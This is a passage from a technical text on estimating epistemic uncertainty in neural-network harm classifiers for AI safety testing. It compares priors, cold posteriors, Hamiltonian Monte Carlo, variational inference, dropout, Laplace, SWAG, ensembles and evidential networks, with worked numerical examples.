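If a score is a weighted sum of 100 features, each equal to +1 or −1, and the weights have variance 1, the score has variance 100 and a standard deviation of 10. A harm probability below 0.01 or above 0.99 requires a score beyond ±4.6, which is less than half a standard deviation from zero, so about 65% of draws are that extreme. Under this prior, an untested prompt is probably either almost perfectly safe or almost certain to cause harm. If the weights instead have variance 1/100, the score has a standard deviation of 1. Only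 about four draws in a million are then that extreme, and 95% of all draws give a harm probability between 0.12 and 0.88.

The smaller variance still implies an average harm rate of 50%, which is far too high for most evaluations. Setting the bias to −3.5 lowers the median harm probability to 3% and the mean to 4.5%, with 95% of draws between 0.4% and 18%. But only 0.02% of draws then exceed 50%, which is too few if the testers expect a small cluster of prompts that nearly always lead to harm. A prior with heavier tails than the normal distribution would make such a cluster more probable.

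The check also has to cover many prompts at once, because they all share the same weights. If 90 of the 100 features have the same value for every prompt, then with unit-variance weights those 90 typically shift all the scores together by about 9.5, while the other ten typically shift each score by about 3.2. In roughly half of all draws, at least 98% of prompts have harm probabilities on the same side of 0.5. Averaging over the draws hides this, because the mean harm rate is still 50%.

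Wenzel, Roth and colleagues found the same pattern in ResNet-20, a 20-layer image classifier (*How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, 2020). They drew its weights from a unit-variance prior and ran the training photographs through the network. A typical draw put nearly all the photographs into the same few of the ten classes, although the average over 100 draws was close to even across the classes. Another common prior, which scales the variance to the size of each layer, gave similar results. Testers should therefore check the harm rate in each draw separately, and how much the harm probability varies between prompts within each draw.

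More labels weaken the prior's influence, because each label adds a term to the log-likelihood while the log-prior enters only once. This effect is weaker in deep networks than in small statistical models. A deep network typically has at least as many weights as data points, so the prior still shapes the posterior (Noci, Roth and colleagues, 2021, *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior*).

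### Which weights to treat as uncertain

A posterior over all the weights of a large network is expensive. Many methods fix most weights at their trained values and put a distribution on the rest, often only on the last layer. Writing φ(x) for the features that reach the last layer and Σ for the posterior covariance of its weights, the variance of the score is

$$\mathrm{Var}(s) = \varphi(x)^\top\,\Sigma\,\varphi(x)$$

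This variance depends on the prompt only through φ(x). If the fixed layers give the cipher prompt nearly the same features as gibberish, its score will have nearly the same variance as gibberish. After training on thousands of gibberish prompts labelled harmless, that variance is small, and every posterior sample will rate the cipher prompt as safe. In the earlier example, the samples could disagree about the cipher prompt only because they processed the cipher differently from one another.

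Testers can also treat only a *LoRA adapter* as uncertain. The adapter is a small set of low-rank weight changes that they train on top of a frozen language model. These changes can affect the features as well as the final sum, but every posterior sample starts from the same frozen model. If that model never learned to decode the cipher, the samples probably can't decode it either.

| Uncertain weights | What posterior samples can disagree about | Ignorance left out |
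|---|---|---|
| Last layer | How much each feature counts | Which features matter in the first place |
| Adapter | How much features count, and limited changes to them | Gaps in the frozen model's knowledge |
| All weights | Anything the network can compute | The network's design, its inputs and the likelihood |

Gillis and Trappenberg find that ensembles of complete networks that have converged to different solutions give the strongest uncertainty estimates, but are also among the methods that require the most computation.

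In *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?*, Sharma, Farquhar and colleagues (2022) dispute the assumption that treating every weight as uncertain is ideal and anything less is a compromise. They prove that a wide enough network with only n random biases before its last layer can match any continuous distribution of outcomes made up of n numbers as closely as desired. The result is trivial for yes-or-no outcomes, as they acknowledge, because a fixed network that outputs the probability p, followed by one random draw, is enough. But such a network has no epistemic uncertainty. The theorem is about representing the distribution of outcomes, so it gives little guidance on how to represent ignorance of the harm probability.

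Their experiments are more relevant. They found no systematic benefit from making every weight uncertain across eight datasets and four ways of approximating the posterior. On a set of photographs in 100 classes, a network classified 79.3% correctly with fixed weights, 77.7% with all weights uncertain, and 79.5% with only the input layer uncertain. Test loss depended on which layers were uncertain. It averaged 0.862 with fixed weights, 0.933 with an uncertain output layer, which is the most popular choice, and 0.834 when the last block of layers was uncertain as well.

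These networks used a crude approximation that treats the weights as independent, which may have put the network with all its weights uncertain at a disadvantage. However, Sharma and colleagues also sampled small networks much more accurately and tested them on inputs from a gap in the training data. Making more weights uncertain improved the predictions at first and then made them worse.

The full posterior is also hard to approximate accurately, even with a lot of computing power. Sharma and colleagues re-examined samples that another team had drawn for an image classifier using 512 specialised processors. Three independent sampling runs gave the same answer on 90% of ordinary test images, but on fewer than 60% for some kinds of distorted image. Approximating a posterior over all the weights therefore doesn't guarantee an accurate result, especially under distribution shift.

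Partly uncertain networks are thus a reasonable choice for prediction, but none of these results shows that they separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty correctly. Testers who worry about new ciphers or languages have good reason to include uncertainty in earlier layers too, not just the last one.

### When no set of weights is right

Bayes' rule compares sets of weights only with one another. As labels accumulate, the posterior narrows around the weights that predict the labels best, even if no set of weights predicts them well.

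For example, suppose a role-play framing and a false claim to be a doctor, each used alone, get the evaluated system to do harm 90% of the time. Using both makes the manipulation easier to detect, so harm occurs only 10% of the time, the same as with neither. The harm model is a weighted sum with one feature for each trick, and all four combinations are equally common. Each trick raises the harm probability when the other is absent and lowers it by the same amount when the other is present, so its best weight is zero and the model predicts 0.5 for every prompt. After 10,000 labels, the posterior standard deviation of that prediction is only about 0.009, although the prediction is always off by 0.4.

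The model's estimate of aleatoric variance is nearly the full variance of 0.25, but the true value is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The remaining 0.16 is squared error that arises because the model cannot represent the interaction. Running each prompt twice would reveal the mistake, because the two outcomes would differ for only 18% of prompts, not the 50% the model predicts.

The guarantees for Bayesian prediction do not cover this case. Wimmer (2025) explains in *Representing and Quantifying Predictive Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that, given enough data, the posterior concentrates on the true model if the prior gives that model a positive probability. The lecture slides *Bayesian Neural Networks & Uncertainty* show that averaging over the posterior minimises the expected prediction error, but the proof also assumes that some set of weights generated the data. Adding a hidden layer would fix the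 problem with the two tricks, but it would not help with operator instructions that nobody recorded or with a judge that makes the same mistake every time.

### Cold posteriors

Wenzel and colleagues also found evidence that the standard choices of prior and likelihood can be wrong in practice. They sharpened the posterior with a *temperature*, T:

$$p_T(w \mid D) \propto \big[p(D \mid w)\,p(w)\big]^{1/T}$$

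At T = 1 this is Bayes' rule. Setting T = 0.1 has the same effect as counting every label ten times and raising the prior to the tenth power. A posterior with T below 1 is called *cold*.

Overcounting the labels improved predictions, although it should make them worse on average if the model were right. On photographs in ten classes, ResNet-20 predicted worse at T = 1 than a single network from ordinary training, but temperatures below 0.1 clearly improved its accuracy and calibration. A network that classified film reviews as positive or negative did best at temperatures between about 0.01 and 0.2. Several earlier teams had used cold posteriors, one of them because of a programming mistake.

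The evidence is against poor sampling as the cause. Wenzel and colleagues generated artificial data from the model itself, which made T = 1 the best setting on average, and their sampling method did perform best there. Noci and colleagues also cite work that found the effect in a model whose posterior has an exact formula, provided the model overestimated the aleatoric uncertainty.

Cooling is awkward for a harm model because it reduces the reported epistemic uncertainty without any new labels. If 3 of 10 runs are harmful and the prior on the harm probability p is uniform, the posterior standard deviation of p is 0.13 at T = 1 and 0.045 at T = 0.1.

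One explanation for the effect is *data augmentation*, which means training on altered copies of the data, such as flipped or cropped photographs. Izmailov and colleagues, in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021), sampled the posterior with a much more exact method and found that the effect disappeared from the photograph task when they trained without augmentation. Noci and colleagues confirmed this with a sampling method that needs less computation. They also noted that the film-review network showed the effect without any augmentation, so augmentation cannot be the only cause.

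Altered copies of training examples are neither independent data nor exact repeats, so it is unclear how much each should count. *How Tempering Fixes Data Augmentation in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2022) argues that cooling the likelihood is enough to correct for this. Nabarro, Fortuin and colleagues (2021), in *Data augmentation in Bayesian neural networks and the cold posterior effect*, built models with a valid likelihood for augmented data and still found the cold posterior effect. Testers face the same problem when they train a harm model on paraphrases of labelled prompts. If they give ten paraphrases the original label and count each in full, they overstate the evidence, much as a low temperature does.

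Label curation is another candidate. Noci and colleagues describe a theory by Aitchison in which a dataset keeps only the items on which all of its S labellers agree. The probability that they all choose a given label is the probability that one labeller chooses it, raised to the power S, which amounts to cooling the likelihood to T = 1/S. Suppose that 70% of raters would call a kind of output harmful and that testers keep only outputs on which three raters agree. All three say "harmful" with probability 0.343 and "harmless" with probability 0.027, so 93% of the remaining labels are harmful. A harm model that treats them as ordinary labels will learn a harm probability of 0.93 instead of 0.7. The simplest remedy is to keep the outputs on which raters disagree and use a binomial likelihood.

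The evidence that curation caused the original finding is mixed. Noci and colleagues produced the effect by filtering artificial labels, but did not find it in a real curated dataset. *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022) also treats curation as only a partial explanation.

The prior may also contribute to the effect, since ResNet-20's prior had failed the predictive check. Wenzel and colleagues tried a range of variances for the Gaussian prior, but the effect remained at every one and grew stronger in larger networks. Noci and colleagues varied the prior's influence by training on random subsets of different sizes, and concluded that the effect is strongly linked to the prior. They also report that other researchers reduced or removed it with heavy-tailed priors. Because augmentation, curation and a bad prior could each produce the effect alone, Noci and colleagues do not expect a single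 fix.

In a chapter of *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024), Zhang, Wu, Ortega and Masegosa prove that a wrong prior or likelihood produces the cold posterior effect only if the posterior *underfits*, meaning that it fits even the training data poorly. Wimmer connects this with the size of modern networks, because adding weights without adding data gives the prior more influence. Part of the spread between posterior samples may therefore come from the prior, and testers might mistake an unsuitable prior for a lack of labels.

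If a colder posterior predicts held-out labels better, testers should first find out whether the prior fails the predictive check, the labels were filtered or copies were miscounted. If they still use a lower temperature, they should report it next to every epistemic estimate, because it changes the estimate as much as extra labels would.

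## Approximating the posterior of a small network

The smallest possible harm model has one parameter. It ignores the prompt and gives every output the same score s, which is the log-odds of harm. If 3 of 20 outputs are harmful and the prior is flat on the log-odds, the posterior has an exact formula. The harm probability p follows a Beta distribution with parameters 3 and 17:

$$\text{density}(p) \propto p^{2}(1-p)^{16}$$

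Its mean is 15%, and 95% of its probability lies between 3.4% and 33%.

A network with hidden layers has no such formula, because the non-linear steps between its layers mix the weights together. Brute force also fails. A tester could evaluate the one-parameter posterior at ten values of s and add up the results, but trying every combination of ten values per weight in a network with 700 weights, which is tiny by current standards, would take 10⁷⁰⁰ evaluations.

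The posterior also has many separate peaks. Some are duplicates, because swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with all their weights, leaves every prediction unchanged. A layer of 16 units has about 21 trillion such arrangements, and missing the duplicates doesn't affect the predictions. But other peaks may give the same predictions on the labelled prompts and different ones on the cipher prompt, and a method that explores only one peak will miss that difference.

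### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

Testers can do without the whole posterior if they can draw samples from it. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo treats the weights as the position of a particle sliding over a landscape whose height is

$$U(w) = -\log p(D \mid w) - \log p(w)$$

Plausible weights lie in the valleys. The denominator of Bayes' rule would only raise or lower the whole landscape, so the method never needs it. Three steps lead from one posterior sample to the next:

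1. Give the particle a random velocity v, with each component drawn from a standard normal distribution.
2. Simulate its motion for many small steps of size ε. The slope of the landscape, ∇U, changes the velocity, and the velocity changes the weights:

$$v \leftarrow v - \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\nabla U(w), \qquad w \leftarrow w + \varepsilon v, \qquad v \leftarrow v - \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\nabla U(w)$$

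3. Compare the total energy, E = U(w) + ½‖v‖², before and after the simulation, and accept the new weights with probability min(1, exp(E_before − E_after)).

A perfect simulation would conserve energy, and the sampler would accept every proposal. If coarse steps add 0.1 to the energy, the acceptance probability is about 90%. After a rejection, the sampler counts the old weights as a sample again.

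The method is slow because every small step needs the gradient over all the labels, and one sample may take thousands of steps. Prediction requires one run of the network per stored sample. However, the samples converge to the exact posterior if the sampler runs long enough with a suitable step size. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) therefore uses it as a "gold standard" for judging faster methods.

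In practice, a run may stay near one peak for all the computing time available. Testers can check for this by starting several runs from different weights and comparing their predictions. Comparing the weights would be misleading, because two runs may have found equivalent copies of the same network. Variants that need less computation estimate the slope from a small batch of labels at each step and usually skip the acceptance test, which introduces an error that more samples do not remove.

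### Mean-field variational inference

Variational inference replaces sampling with optimisation. It starts from a simple family of distributions and searches for the member, q, that is closest to the posterior. The mean-field version gives each weight its own bell curve, independent of all the others:

$$q(w) = \prod_i N(w_i;\, \mu_i, \sigma_i^2)$$

The measure of distance is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, KL(q‖p), which is the average of log q − log p over weights drawn from q. Computing the divergence from the posterior directly would require the denominator p(D), but an identity avoids this:

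$$\log p(D) = \Big\{\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(D \mid w)] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\|\, p(w)\big)\Big\} + \mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\|\, p(w \mid D)\big)$$

The left-hand side does not depend on q. Anything that raises the part in braces, the *evidence lower bound*, must therefore lower the distance to the posterior by the same amount. The bound rises as q fits the labels better and falls as q moves away from the prior. For a weight whose prior is centred on zero with variance σ₀², the penalty for moving away is

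$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\sigma_i^2 + \mu_i^2}{\sigma_0^2} - 1 - \log\frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sigma_0^2}\right)$$

Giving a weight a zero-centred bell curve ten times narrower than its prior adds a penalty of 1.8, so narrowing it that far is worthwhile only if the expected log-likelihood rises by more than 1.8. A weight that affects none of the labels keeps its prior.

At each training step, the algorithm draws a standard normal number εᵢ for every weight, sets wᵢ = μᵢ + σᵢεᵢ, and adjusts μ and σ to raise the bound. Gillis and Trappenberg note that training both μ and σ for each weight doubles the number of parameters and adds significant overhead. Prediction normally requires many draws from q. In *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks*, Klein (2025) replaced these draws with formulas that carry a mean and a variance through each layer, and reported that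 prediction on small processors became several orders of magnitude faster.

The independence assumption can make the approximation overconfident on unfamiliar prompts, where testers need a warning. Suppose that nearly every training prompt with a role-play framing also contains a false claim to be a doctor. The labels then determine the sum of the two features' weights much better than either weight alone. If the posterior is a bell curve and the two weights have equal variances and a correlation of −0.95, the best mean-field approximation has only 1 − 0.95², or about 10%, of each weight's true variance. The standard deviation of the score will be 3.2 times too small on a prompt with only the role-play framing, and 1.4 times too large on a prompt with both features.

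Mean-field inference also tends to fit a single peak of the posterior, because the divergence is very large when q gives probability to weights that have almost none under the posterior.

### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random subset of a network's units at each step, so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. Most users turn it off for prediction. In 2016, Gal and Ghahramani proposed leaving it on, running the same input many times with different units switched off, and treating each run as a posterior sample. In the simplest version, each weight is its learned value μᵢ multiplied by a random switch:

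$$w_i = \frac{b_i}{r}\,\mu_i, \qquad b_i = 1 \text{ with probability } r, \text{ otherwise } 0$$

A network that already uses dropout needs no extra training. By default, the code that accompanies *Bayesian Neural Networks & Uncertainty* runs the network thirty times per prompt, which takes thirty times as much computation as one prediction but requires storing only one network.

The spread depends on the keep rate r, which the designer usually chooses. With a learned weight of 2 and a keep rate of 0.9, the weight is 2.22 in 90% of runs and 0 in the rest, which gives a standard deviation of 0.67. The standard deviation is the same whether the value of 2 came from 20 labels or 20,000. An epistemic estimate should shrink as the number of labels grows, so testers who use dropout should at least choose the rate by how well the averaged predictions fit held-out labels.

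### The Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation takes a network that ordinary training has already produced and fits a bell curve to the posterior around its best weights, w\*:

$$q(w) = N\big(w^*, \Lambda^{-1}\big), \qquad \Lambda = \nabla^2 U(w^*)$$

The matrix Λ, called the *Hessian*, contains the second derivatives of the landscape. A small change in the weights makes the fit much worse where the landscape curves sharply, so the bell curve is narrow there.

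The one-parameter harm model needs only a few lines of arithmetic. With 3 harmful outputs in 20 and a flat prior on the log-odds, the landscape is

$$U(s) = -3\log p - 17\log(1-p), \qquad p = \mathrm{logistic}(s)$$

The slope of the negative log posterior is 20p − 3, which is zero at p = 0.15, so the mode is s = log(0.15/0.85) = −1.73. The second derivative there is 20p(1 − p) = 2.55, which gives a standard deviation of 1/√2.55 = 0.63. The 95% interval for the log-odds is −1.73 ± 1.96 × 0.63, which is −2.96 to −0.51. The logistic function converts this to harm probabilities of about 5% to 38%.

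| | Laplace | Exact posterior |
|---|---|---|
| Mean log-odds | −1.73 | −1.88 |
| Standard deviation of the log-odds | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Mean harm probability | 16.7% | 15.0% |
| 95% interval for the harm probability | 4.9% to 37.6% | 3.4% to 33.1% |

The exact posterior has a longer tail towards low log-odds, which a symmetric bell curve cannot match, so the Laplace interval lies too high. The error shrinks with more data. With 30 harmful outputs in 200, the Laplace and exact intervals differ by less than half a percentage point at either end.

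Rare harms cause a worse problem. If none of the 20 outputs is harmful, the fit keeps improving as the log-odds of harm fall, so under a flat prior the posterior has no peak to approximate. Testers then need a prior that keeps the log-odds within bounds, and their result will depend heavily on that prior.

For a full network, a common approximation to the Hessian adds up one term per label:

$$\Lambda \approx \sum_{i=1}^n p_i(1-p_i)\,g_i g_i^\top + \frac{1}{\sigma^2}I$$

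Here gᵢ is the gradient of the score for prompt i with respect to the weights, and σ² is the prior variance. In the one-parameter model every gᵢ is 1, and the sum is again 20 × 0.1275 = 2.55. The matrix has 490,000 entries for 700 weights but a trillion for a million weights, so users of larger networks restrict it to the last layer or compress it. *Instance-Level Post Hoc Uncertainty Quantification in Object Detection* (2026) lists low-rank approximation and Kronecker factorization, which builds each layer's block from two much smaller matrices, as ways to compress it.

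Prediction can be cheap too. If the score has mean m and variance v, then

$$P(H=1 \mid x, D) \approx \mathrm{logistic}\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1+\pi v/8}}\right)$$

MacKay called this adjustment of the output "moderation" in 1992. For m = −1.73 and v = 0.39 it gives 16.6%, close to the 16.7% in the table. The method's main weakness in deep networks is that it describes the posterior around only one peak and omits all the others.

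### SWAG and deep ensembles

SWAG, short for stochastic weight averaging–Gaussian, also fits a bell curve, but takes its width from the path of the training algorithm. After ordinary training, the testers continue with a fairly large constant step size, so that the weights keep moving around the valley, and save a snapshot wₜ at regular intervals. The mean of the T snapshots is the centre of the bell curve. Its covariance combines the separate variance of each weight with the directions in which the last R snapshots moved:

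$$\bar w = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^T w_t, \qquad \Sigma = \frac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{diag}(\text{variances}) + \frac{1}{2(R-1)}\sum_{t=T-R+1}^{T}(w_t-\bar w)(w_t-\bar w)^\top$$

SWAG needs only modest extra training. With R = 20, the testers store about 22 times as many numbers as for one network, and for each posterior sample they must draw from the bell curve and run the network. The spread of the snapshots depends on the step size as well as the posterior. Near the bottom of a single valley in the loss, doubling a small step size roughly doubles their variance, even with the same labels. Running SWAG from several random starts (MultiSWAG) at least covers more than one peak of the posterior.

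A *deep ensemble* covers several peaks of the posterior. The testers train M networks on the same labels, each with different random initial weights and a different data order. They then average the networks' harm probabilities, treating each network as a posterior sample.

An ensemble of M networks takes M times as much compute and memory as one network, for both training and prediction. *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2025) used ensembles of five and ten. The method needs no change to the training code, and the networks can train in parallel. However, small ensembles tend to underestimate mutual information, because a few networks rarely show the full range of disagreement.

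On the one-parameter model, however, a deep ensemble captures none of the posterior's spread. The loss has only one minimum, so every network ends at −1.73 and gives a harm probability of 15%, while the exact posterior runs from 3% to 33%. The same happens when testers train several copies of only the last layer on fixed features with weight decay. That loss also has a single minimum, so the copies disagree only if training stops too early. For such models, the Laplace approximation works better and takes less compute.

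### Checking the approximations against long sampling runs

For years nobody knew how far these approximations were from the true posterior of a modern network. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021), Izmailov and colleagues tried to find out by running Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. Their main test was a 20-layer network that sorts photographs into ten classes. Each posterior sample took about 70,000 small steps, and each step required computing a gradient over the whole training set. They made three independent runs, which Sharma and colleagues later re-examined.

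On ordinary test photographs, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo classified 89.6% correctly, compared with 88.5% for deep ensembles, 86.5% for mean-field inference and 83.4% for a single network. Deep ensembles chose the same class as the long sampling runs on 91.5% of photographs, compared with 88.8% for mean-field inference and 94.0% for a separate run of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. Deep ensembles are not designed to follow Bayes' rule, yet they came closer to the long runs than mean-field inference, which is designed to approximate the posterior.

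The reference samples are probably the best available approximation of such a posterior, but they are not exact. A forum post, *This paper claims to sample the Bayesian posterior of NN training*, argues that the sampler did not cover the posterior properly. The runs agree imperfectly with one another, and much less on distorted images, which supports at least part of that complaint.

The advantage disappeared under distribution shift. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo classified 44% of strongly pixelated photographs correctly, while a single network classified 69%. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) traced the failure to weights that the training data don't constrain. In a set of handwritten digits, for example, the corner pixels are always black, with a value of zero. The weights attached to them don't affect predictions on the training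 data, so their posterior is the same as their prior. When noise makes the corners grey, each posterior sample multiplies the new values by random weights. A single network ignores the corners because ordinary training with weight decay has shrunk those weights to zero.

Izmailov and colleagues also found the problem in small networks and with a different prior. One Bayesian neural network did no better than guessing on digits altered by fog or a change in brightness, while an ensemble of ten networks kept its accuracy above 90%. Lowering the temperature to 0.01 did not significantly improve results on average.

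The same mechanism can be useful in a harm model. Suppose one input marks encoded text, and no training prompt is encoded. The marker's weight keeps its prior, so the posterior samples spread out on the first encoded prompt, which correctly reflects that such prompts are untested. An ordinary network would set the weight to zero and ignore the marker. The mechanism becomes a problem when many irrelevant features that were constant in training change together later. If 100 of them switch from 0 to 1 and each weight has a prior variance of 1, the score gains a random component with a standard deviation of 10, which swamps what the model has learned.

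Izmailov and colleagues propose a prior with low variance in directions in which the training data do not vary, and it made their networks more robust. Testers should apply it selectively, because it would suppress the warning from the marker as well as the random component.

### Newer comparisons

Long sampling runs are far more practical for small networks. *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2026) used networks with three hidden layers of 16 units, about 700 weights, to predict numerical outcomes. Sampling gave better predictions and uncertainty estimates than approximations such as Laplace and mean-field inference. One of the paper's methods trains an ensemble of ten networks, then starts a sampling run of 1,000 draws from each. The ensemble covers several peaks of the posterior, and the sampling captures the spread around each.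 This method suits a small harm model well, although the evidence comes from numerical outcomes rather than yes-or-no labels.

For large networks, ensembles remain hard to beat on some tasks. *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026) compared many methods on a 50-layer network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. Deep ensembles clearly outperformed a single network at recognising images from unfamiliar sources, but a single network was highly competitive at setting aside the images it was most likely to misclassify. Testers who only want to send doubtful outputs to a human reviewer should therefore compare any Bayesian method with a single network's harm probability before adopting it.

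The activation function, the non-linear function applied between layers, can matter as much as the inference method. Klein trained networks by both sampling and variational inference and found that the activation function strongly influenced their convergence, accuracy and uncertainty estimates.

### Whether ensembles and dropout are Bayesian

Wilson and Izmailov argued in 2020 that deep ensembles can be called Bayesian because they are a rough but efficient approximation to the posterior predictive integral, which here gives the harm probability. Two weight sets from the same loss valley tend to give similar predictions, so a thousand samples from one valley may add less to the average than ten networks from ten valleys. Ensembles also give predictions close to those of the long sampling runs, which supports this view.

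However, the procedure does not ensure that the ensemble follows the posterior. It weights every member equally, even if one member's valley holds much less posterior probability than another's. It also misses the spread within each valley, which may be the entire spread, as the one-parameter example shows. *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning* describes ensembles as "lacking a fully Bayesian interpretation". Researchers have proposed changes that bring ensembles closer to the posterior. *Anchored ensembles* pull each member towards its own random draw from the prior, and *repulsive ensembles* add a training term that pushes the members apart.

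Dropout has a stronger formal justification, because Gal and Ghahramani showed that training with it can be read as variational inference, where randomly dropping units defines the approximating distribution. But at a fixed keep rate, that distribution cannot narrow around a learned weight however many labels are added, so the derivation is little assurance that the spread measures epistemic uncertainty.

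Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, explain the success of ensembles without relying on a posterior. They start from the *bootstrap*, which estimates how much a result would change if the data had been different. For each network, they give the training examples random weights that add up to one and train on the reweighted data. In the one-parameter model, the total weight on the 3 harmful outputs follows a Beta distribution with parameters 3 and 17, so the harm probabilities from the reweighted fits have exactly the same distribution as the posterior. Jain and Bates prove that, in more general models, the bootstrap estimate of mutual information approaches the Bayesian one as data accumulates, if the model is correct and has a single best set of parameters.

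Jain and Bates then divide the bootstrap estimate into a part from reweighting the data and a part from the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. A deep ensemble varies only the seed. In four tasks covering everyday photographs, skin lesions and news articles, the data part was 0.21 to 0.55 times the seed part. The ensemble's mutual information was 0.83 to 0.94 times the seed part and ranked the inputs in nearly the same order. They conclude that ensembles work because they capture the larger component.

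Their figures also suggest that ensembles miss part of the bootstrap estimate. The ensemble's share, divided by the sum of both parts, was about 78% on the ten-class photographs but only about 54% on the skin lesions, which had just 900 training images. Many harm evaluations have similarly few labels. Reweighting the labels for each member would recover the missing part without extra training compute, but a small ensemble could then no longer separate the two parts.

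The theory does not fully cover the experiments. The proof assumes that a network has a single best set of weights, which Jain and Bates acknowledge is doubtful for deep networks. If training always found that set, the seed part would be zero. The proof therefore applies to cases like the one-parameter model, while the experiments concern networks in which the seed matters most. The bootstrap also does not detect errors that every network shares, such as those that made the ensemble of eight tested by Johnson and colleagues overconfident.

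Testers need to know whether an ensemble's spread shrinks at the right rate as labels accumulate and widens on unfamiliar prompts. They can check this with repeated labels, and it matters little to them whether the ensemble counts as Bayesian.

### Evidential networks

All six methods either run several networks or add a calculation after training. An *evidential network* instead learns to output a whole distribution over the harm probability in a single pass. For a yes-or-no outcome, it outputs two positive numbers, α and β, which define a Beta distribution with

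$$\text{mean} = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}, \qquad \text{variance} = \frac{\alpha\beta}{(\alpha+\beta)^2(\alpha+\beta+1)}$$

The sum α + β acts as an amount of evidence. With α = β = 500, the predicted distribution over the harm probability is concentrated near 0.5, while with α = β = 1, every value from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. This appears to capture exactly the difference between the familiar prompt and the unfamiliar one, using only as much compute as an ordinary prediction.

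It is difficult to train the network to output the right amount of evidence. One natural loss is the negative log of the mean probability assigned to the label. This loss is 0.69 for both α = β = 1 and α = β = 500, so it does not favour either output. Another is the negative log probability of the label, averaged over the Beta distribution. It falls from 1.00 at α = β = 1 to 0.69 at α = β = 500, and approaches its limit of 0.693 as the evidence grows further. Minimising this loss therefore pushes the evidence towards infinity on every prompt, including those for which the network has no relevant training data. Designers add a penalty that pulls the output back towards α = β = 1, but the reported evidence then depends on the strength of the penalty.

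Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023), in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, proved that no cleverer loss on ordinary labels can solve this. The core of the argument is short. Suppose a forecaster's honest belief about the harm probability is a distribution with mean p̄, and the forecaster reports some distribution R. When the label H arrives, the loss is L(R, H). The expected loss is

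$$\bar p\,L(R,1) + (1-\bar p)\,L(R,0)$$

The expected loss depends on the belief only through its mean. The honest beliefs about the familiar prompt and the cipher prompt both have a mean of 0.5, so any report has the same expected loss on both prompts, and the best report is also the same. No choice of L can therefore make honest reporting the uniquely best policy on both prompts.

The proof covers only losses that compare a report with one label at a time. It does not cover losses that use pairs of labels from the same prompt, as Johnson and colleagues' networks do. A Bayesian neural network avoids the problem differently. It gets its spread by applying Bayes' rule to a prior and a likelihood, so it does not need a loss that rewards the right spread, but the spread will be wrong if the prior is bad.

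Evidential networks lack such a guarantee, and Hofman and colleagues found little sign that they are useful in practice. The two they tested were worse than an ordinary single network at identifying doubtful predictions and among the worst methods at recognising unfamiliar images.

If testers can run only one pass, better alternatives include networks that measure how close a new input's features are to those of the training data. Gillis and Trappenberg rate several of these among the best methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs. But these methods, like a posterior over only the last layer, can miss a cipher that the network represents as gibberish.

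### Choosing a method

The choice of method depends largely on how many weights the testers treat as uncertain. A harm model with a few hundred or a few thousand weights is small enough for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, preferably with one run started from each member of an ensemble. For a single layer on top of fixed features, the Laplace approximation is usually sufficient, and a short sampling run can check it. Larger networks need a deep ensemble with reweighted labels. Several of these methods also have versions for LoRA adapters whose weights are treated as uncertain. In the table, K is the number of posterior samples and M is the number of networks in the ensemble.

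| Method | Training cost | Prediction cost | Typical error | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | Very high: many full passes over the labels per sample | K runs | Stays near one peak; unstable when irrelevant features change | Small networks, and checking other methods |
| Mean-field variational inference | Twice the parameters, slower training | K runs, or one with special formulas | Too narrow on new combinations of features | Networks too large to sample, with little memory to spare |
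| Monte Carlo dropout | None beyond ordinary training | K runs | Width depends on the keep rate, not on the number of labels | A quick first look at an existing network |
| Laplace approximation | One calculation after training | One run with a formula | Symmetric, and limited to one peak | The last layer, or an existing small network |
| SWAG | A short extension of training | K runs | Width depends on the step size | An existing network when retraining is too expensive |
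| Deep ensemble | M training runs | M runs | Misses the spread within each valley and shared errors | Larger networks with several valleys |
| Evidential network | About the same as ordinary training | One run | Reported evidence depends on the penalty | Not recommended for measuring epistemic uncertainty |

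## Approximating the posterior of a language-model harm classifier

Recognising a disguised harmful request takes much of what a large language model has already learned, so testers often fine-tune one as the harm model. They can add a final layer that outputs a score, or have the model answer "safe" or "unsafe" and take the difference between the scores of the two words. In both cases the logistic function turns the score into a harm probability. Bayes' rule applies as before, but the number of weights makes the posterior hard to compute. A bell curve over 8 billion weights has a covariance matrix with 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries, and every step of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo would need a gradient through the whole model.

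Even ordinary training is expensive at this size. Li, Zhang and Giannakis (2026), in *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models*, give a rule of thumb of 16 gigabytes of graphics memory per billion weights, or about 128 gigabytes to fine-tune an 8-billion-weight model in full. A LoRA adapter avoids most of this cost. It leaves each large weight matrix W₀ frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices:

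$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If W₀ is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, B is 4,096 × r and A is r × 4,096. With rank r = 8, the adapter has 65,536 weights, compared with 16.8 million in W₀.

Because the prior is now on the adapter's weights, centring it on zero favours small changes to the pretrained model. Before training on any labels, the harm model's predictions therefore roughly match the pretrained model's. Testers can still run a prior predictive check by drawing random adapters from the prior.

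### A Bayesian last layer on frozen features

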